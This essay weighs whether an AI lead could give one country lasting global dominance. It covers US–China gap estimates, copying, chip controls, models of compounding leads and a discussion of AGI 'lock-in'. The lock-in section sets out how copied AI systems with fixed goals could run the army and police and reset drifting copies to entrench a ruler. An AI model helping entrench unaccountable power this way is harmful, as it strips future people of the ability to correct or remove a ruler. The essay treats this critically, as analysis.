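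The historian Paul Kennedy gave the cost problem its best-known name, "imperial overstretch", in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). A great power takes on commitments while it is rich and keeps them after its share of world output has fallen, so it can no longer defend them all at once. Britain allied with Japan in 1902 partly because it could not match every rival's navy in every ocean. In February 1947 it told the United States it could no longer afford to support Greece and Turkey.

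Kennedy thought the United States risked the same fate, but the Soviet Union collapsed first. American military spending fell from about 6 percent of national income in the mid-1980s to about 3 percent in the late 1990s, while the country's lead over others grew. A leading country can sometimes escape overstretch, through luck or by cutting its commitments, and machines that did the work of soldiers and officials would make escape easier.

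A leader can also destroy its own advantage by inventing something better. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in February 1906, carried ten 12-inch guns when most battleships had four heavy ones, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. Britain owned far more of the older ships than anyone else, so it lost the most when they became obsolete. Germany could then start building the new type from nearly the same position as Britain.

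Admiral John Fisher, who pushed the dreadnought design through, had good reasons for it. The United States and Japan were already planning similar ships, and Britain could build them faster than any other country. In August 1914 Britain had about three dreadnought battleships for every two German ones. But its lead in older ships had been wider, and keeping its lead in dreadnoughts had raised the navy's annual budget from about £31 million to more than £50 million.

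The closest parallel in AI to the dreadnought would be a discovery that made today's huge data centres unnecessary. Shipyards could not turn old battleships into dreadnoughts, but the country with the most chips could probably run the new method on them and stay ahead. It would lose its lead only if the discovery made the chips much less useful.

Inventing a technology may also matter less than using it widely. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied three industrial revolutions. In each, the country that gained most had spread a general-purpose technology, one with uses in many industries, through its whole economy. Germany led the world in chemicals before 1914, but the United States became the leading economy largely through machine tools, which American firms used to make products from sewing machines to cars. The country also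 trained many ordinary mechanical engineers to work with these tools. Japan's strength in consumer electronics and memory chips led many people in the 1980s to expect it to overtake the United States, but American businesses adopted computers more widely.

Three cases are not many, and the changes Ding studied took decades because people had to learn new skills. An AI system that could reorganise a factory and train its staff might spread within a few years, leaving the inventor less time to lose its lead through slow adoption.

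### The gap between American and Chinese AI

How close China looks to the United States in AI depends on the unit of measurement. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 percent on 9 October, the lowest on record. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index.

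These percentages are hard to interpret because a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 in December 2025 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 145, about 5 percent less. GPT-4, which was almost three years old by then and far weaker, scored only 17 percent below GPT-5.2.

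Time is a better measure of the lead. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, compared models released up to December 2025 and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The true American lead may be larger, because it also depends on unreleased models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the estimate because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for a while, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

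Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the lag of open models behind closed ones is a related measure of China's lag. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January. On cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute found Chinese open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV reported. On similar tasks, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that China's GLM-5.3 was the best open model in late 2026 and matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

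The gap may now be widening. On 27 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that it could reach nine months. The US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu, which makes GLM, had reportedly delayed its releases. On Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly lowered Chinese scores, so part of that difference comes from the new tests rather than a wider gap in ability.

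All these estimates are below the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure. They measure quality but not price, which affects how many people use a model. In a Bloomberg Businessweek test, published in Spanish in El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), seven models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked completely. The site cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with the Chinese model Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, although it cost only $4.35 with a cheap OpenAI model.

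Polsia, a San Francisco startup, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from Shanghai. If Ding is right, the American economy gains from such choices because its firms use more AI. American AI companies gain much less because they lose customers.

### How far copying can take a follower

Britain tried to keep its industrial secrets by banning skilled textile workers from emigrating and banning exports of textile machinery. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in a Derbyshire mill, sailed to America anyway in 1789 and helped rebuild the machines in Rhode Island from memory. Parliament dropped the ban on emigration in 1824 and the last of the machinery bans in 1843.

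Copying is much quicker in AI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Epoch nevertheless doubts that imitation can make up for a large shortage of computing power.

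According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about sixteen times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, and that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk thinks imitation as a whole recovers slightly more, because followers can also buy training data later at a much lower price, read about new methods and steal secrets. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader.

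Copying the leader's models keeps a follower close but cannot put it ahead, and it works only while the follower has access to those models. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy in that time, so the gap might hardly change. American companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its latest defences cut the data copiers can collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects people to find ways around them.

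China relies on American hardware as well. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States makes about fifty times as much AI computing power as China. American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's computing power at the end of 2027. Chinese companies mostly rent these chips abroad, especially in Malaysia and Singapore. Huawei designs its own chips, but it could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of those it made in 2026.

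China's position just behind the United States is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that catch-up will last, because the US government could still restrict both the copying and the chips.

### When a lead feeds on itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models when a head start in AI fades and when it compounds. In the simplest version, the leader has better AI and uses it more widely. Both gaps shrink as the follower copies the leader. But better AI leads to wider use, which provides experience that helps improve the AI.

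Suppose copying shrinks the quality gap at a yearly rate *a* and the gap in use at a yearly rate *b*, while *c* and *d* measure how strongly each gap widens the other. The lead compounds if *cd* is greater than *ab*. If *a* and *b* are both 0.2, *ab* is 0.04. The lead then fades if *c* and *d* are both 0.1, since *cd* is 0.01, but grows if they are both 0.9, since *cd* is 0.81, even though the follower copies just as fast. If AI speeds up AI research enough for the quality gap to grow by itself, *a* is negative and the lead compounds as long as *b*, *c* and *d* are positive.

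Sytsma ran a fuller version thousands of times with different inputs. The lead faded in only about 20 percent of runs. In roughly 40 to 60 percent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader was at least a hundred times richer than the follower after twenty years. Self-improving AI was present in 96 percent of these extreme cases.

The percentages depend heavily on the inputs Sytsma chose. He drew the quality gap's own yearly growth rate uniformly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so by assumption AI improved itself in about five-eighths of the runs. Nobody knows the real rate, and Sytsma says his results are not forecasts.

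His results about resistance depend less on how often each case occurs. He tested a follower that waited until the leader was five times as rich, then made a strong effort to restrict the leader's hardware and slow its research. This prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the extreme cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of those with it. A government that expects AI to improve itself therefore has a strong reason to act early, and preventive sabotage rests on the same reasoning.

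### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might gain a decisive strategic advantage without threatening anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that when two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. AI could change this by letting countries turn output directly into more workers, in the form of chips and robots, which would produce more output. Growth would speed up as an economy got bigger, so a large economy would grow faster than a small one.

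Suppose one bloc produces 60 and another produces 40. They neither trade nor copy each other, and each bloc's percentage growth rate is proportional to its output, starting at 1 percent a year for the larger bloc. After 90 years the larger bloc produces 600 and the smaller one 100. After 99 years they produce about 6,000 and 118, and the larger bloc's share of the total has risen from 60 percent to 98 percent. The formula fails a year later, when the larger bloc's output becomes infinite, but the smaller bloc's share is negligible before then.

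Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow everyone else, because countries that trade with each other grow as one bloc. The leader would need more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, though it and its allies together already have more than half. Forethought estimates that an AI boom as favourable to the United States as the industrial revolution was to Britain would raise the US share to about 70 percent.

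Forethought finds the objection about copying most convincing. American AI would be most valuable when combined with factories and workers, and most of those are abroad. If an American system showed a German factory how to build better robots, those robots would stay in Germany and build more. To prevent this, the US government would have to block extremely profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought thinks a coalition against authoritarian states, or a small group that had seized power in the United States, might do that.

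A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to become rarer once AI systems do the research, because no human employees will know the secrets and foreign spies will have nobody to recruit.

A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If the leading country claimed most of the rest, others might later match its technology but would have far fewer resources to use it on.

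Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth anywhere near this much. China has also stayed roughly half a year behind since 2023, which looks more like a stable gap than a runaway lead. But people still did most AI research during those years, and China could copy freely.

Political pressure may push the leader to keep going anyway. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would let the United States slow down, and getting no clear answer from anyone.

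### How an order could stop changing

When Stalin died in March 1953, his successors, most of whom had served him loyally, released more than a million prisoners within months. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) attribute the instability of past institutions partly to the ageing and death of leaders, foreign intervention, and social changes that favour new values. They argue that AGI would make it possible to remove these sources of change.

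A ruler who wanted his goals to last would begin by recording them exactly. Written laws do this poorly, because judges in later centuries have to apply them to situations the ruler never imagined and may interpret them as they please. An AI system that shared the ruler's goals could serve as the record instead, and anyone unsure what he would have wanted could start up the original system and ask it.

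Computers can also keep such a record from decaying. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted between two checks, and at every check the majority of copies corrects the rest. The majority is wrong in about 3 checks out of a million with three copies, and in about 1 out of 8 trillion with nine. The copies have to fail independently, so the ruler would keep them far apart.

AI systems would then enforce the goals by running the army, the police and the economy. Nobody would need to inherit power, because systems that can be copied do not have to die. If one system's aims began to change as it learned, the others could compare it with the stored original and reset it. If the order were a singleton, no foreign state would exist to interfere.

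Finnveden and colleagues conclude that institutions of this kind could pursue a wide variety of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. An order can last that long if its annual risk of collapse is low enough. With a 1 percent risk each year, it has an even chance of surviving for 69 years. With a risk of one in a million, that rises to about 690,000 years.

The argument depends on giving AI systems goals that stay fixed, which no one can yet do reliably. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and new experiences can change them. If AI values work the same way, a system that keeps learning may slowly drift, and the systems that check it may drift too. A ruler could stop these systems from learning, but they would then cope badly with new problems. Even an imperfect lock-in could last a very long time, though, perhaps ten thousand years, which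 is longer than all of written history.

A lock-in could also protect freedom. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, and it leaves most other questions to later voters. A dominant power could permanently fix a few such rules. But its founders would have to choose the right ones at the first attempt, and people confident enough to seize control of the world might also fix many rules that should be left to later generations.

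### What Europe gained when Rome did not return

People who lived under a bad hegemon could hope that their descendants would outlast it. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe eventually became rich because no one rebuilt the Roman Empire. At its height Rome ruled roughly four-fifths of Europe's people, and no later power came close. In China, by contrast, new dynasties repeatedly reunited the country after it broke apart.

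Europe's rulers had to compete, so they bargained with merchants and parliaments for money, and people with unwelcome ideas could go elsewhere. After Portugal turned down Christopher Columbus, he persuaded Castile to back him. China's Ming dynasty sent enormous fleets as far as Africa, but the voyages ended when the court lost interest in the 1430s, and no rival Chinese court could continue them.

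Suppose each ruler has a 30 percent chance of allowing some valuable new idea. A single empire will allow it 30 percent of the time, but at least one of five independent states will allow it 83 percent of the time, and the others can then copy it. But if each of the five states also has a 30 percent chance of building a weapon that could kill everyone, at least one will probably build it.

Song China (960–1279) looks like a counter-example to Scheidel. It was one large state, yet it had paper money, gunpowder weapons and an iron industry far ahead of Europe's. Scheidel replies that the Song emperors faced strong rival states to the north, so their dynasty may support his argument. India is a harder case for him. It was divided for long periods but did not industrialise, so competition was clearly not sufficient for growth, though it may have been necessary for Europe's.

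It also caused terrible suffering. The Thirty Years' War of 1618–48 killed perhaps five million people or more in central Europe, and the states that survived such wars went on to conquer much of the world. The economic benefits came more than a thousand years after the western empire fell, so dozens of generations suffered without sharing in them.

The argument that growth depends on competition may not apply to AI-secured dominance, since one ruler with enough AI researchers might produce many inventions without it. The concern about uncorrected mistakes applies more strongly because, as Bostrom noted, a singleton would have no outside societies to correct it.

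### Survival against the quality of what survives

Dominance might still be worth these dangers if it made humanity much more likely to survive. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 percent under rivalry between states and 95 percent under dominance, and that if humanity survives, the future is worth 1 on average after rivalry and *v* after dominance. If extinction counts as 0, the expected values are 0.8 for rivalry and 0.95*v* for dominance. Dominance is better only if *v* is more than 0.8 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84.

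So a locked-in future could be up to 16 percent worse and still be the better choice. This margin depends on the two survival rates, which are made up. If rivalry gave only a 50 percent chance of survival, the future under dominance would need to be worth only 0.53. If rivalry gave a 90 percent chance, it would need to be worth 0.95. The attempt to gain dominance could also kill everyone. If the chance of that were 10 percent, the survival rate for dominance would fall from 95 percent to 85.5 percent, and the future under dominance would need to be worth at least 0.94.

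Quality matters so much here because dominance could be permanent. Suppose humanity survives for a million years and a tyranny rules the world for the first two centuries. That is 0.02 percent of the time, so if people recovered fully afterwards, *v* would be very close to 1 and dominance would easily be the better option. A permanent tyranny could reduce *v* to almost nothing.

Some locked-in futures could be worse than extinction, for example if a cruel ruler kept billions of people alive in misery. Suppose dominance leads to either a good future or a very bad one. The table shows how likely the bad future can be before rivalry becomes the better choice, using the original survival rates of 80 and 95 percent.

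| Value of the bad future | Highest acceptable chance if the good future is worth 1 | Highest acceptable chance if the good future is worth 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 16% | 30% |
| −1 (as bad as the good future under rivalry is good) | 8% | 16% |
| −10 | 1.4% | 3.2% |

If a bad future is worth −10, someone who thinks a benevolent dominant power would do better than rival states still has to be about 97 percent sure of getting one to prefer dominance. Rivalry could also produce terrible futures, which its average value of 1 already includes, but a terrible government is less likely to control everyone when there are several states.

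People's moral views determine which values they put into this calculation. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will see extinction chiefly as the death of about eight billion people. Raising the chance of survival from 80 to 95 percent would save about 1.2 billion lives in expectation, and the state of the world in a million years would hardly matter to them. Someone who cares most that everyone has a safe and decent life might value a mild, permanent world government at 0.9, which gives dominance an expected value of 0.86, slightly better than rivalry.

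A total utilitarian adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, so she would count extinction as an enormous loss. But she may also think that a comfortable, stagnant world wastes most of the future's potential. If she values that world at 0.1, dominance is worth less than 0.1 in total, far below rivalry. Someone who thinks preventing extreme suffering matters most will look at the bottom row of the table, or use a number much lower than −10.

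Pettit's followers object to living at anyone's mercy, so they would put a lower value on life under even a kind ruler if no one could remove that ruler. If they valued that life at 0.7, dominance would be worth 0.67 and they would choose rivalry. They might accept a dominant power that later generations could vote out, but it would have to give up the ability to block every challenge.
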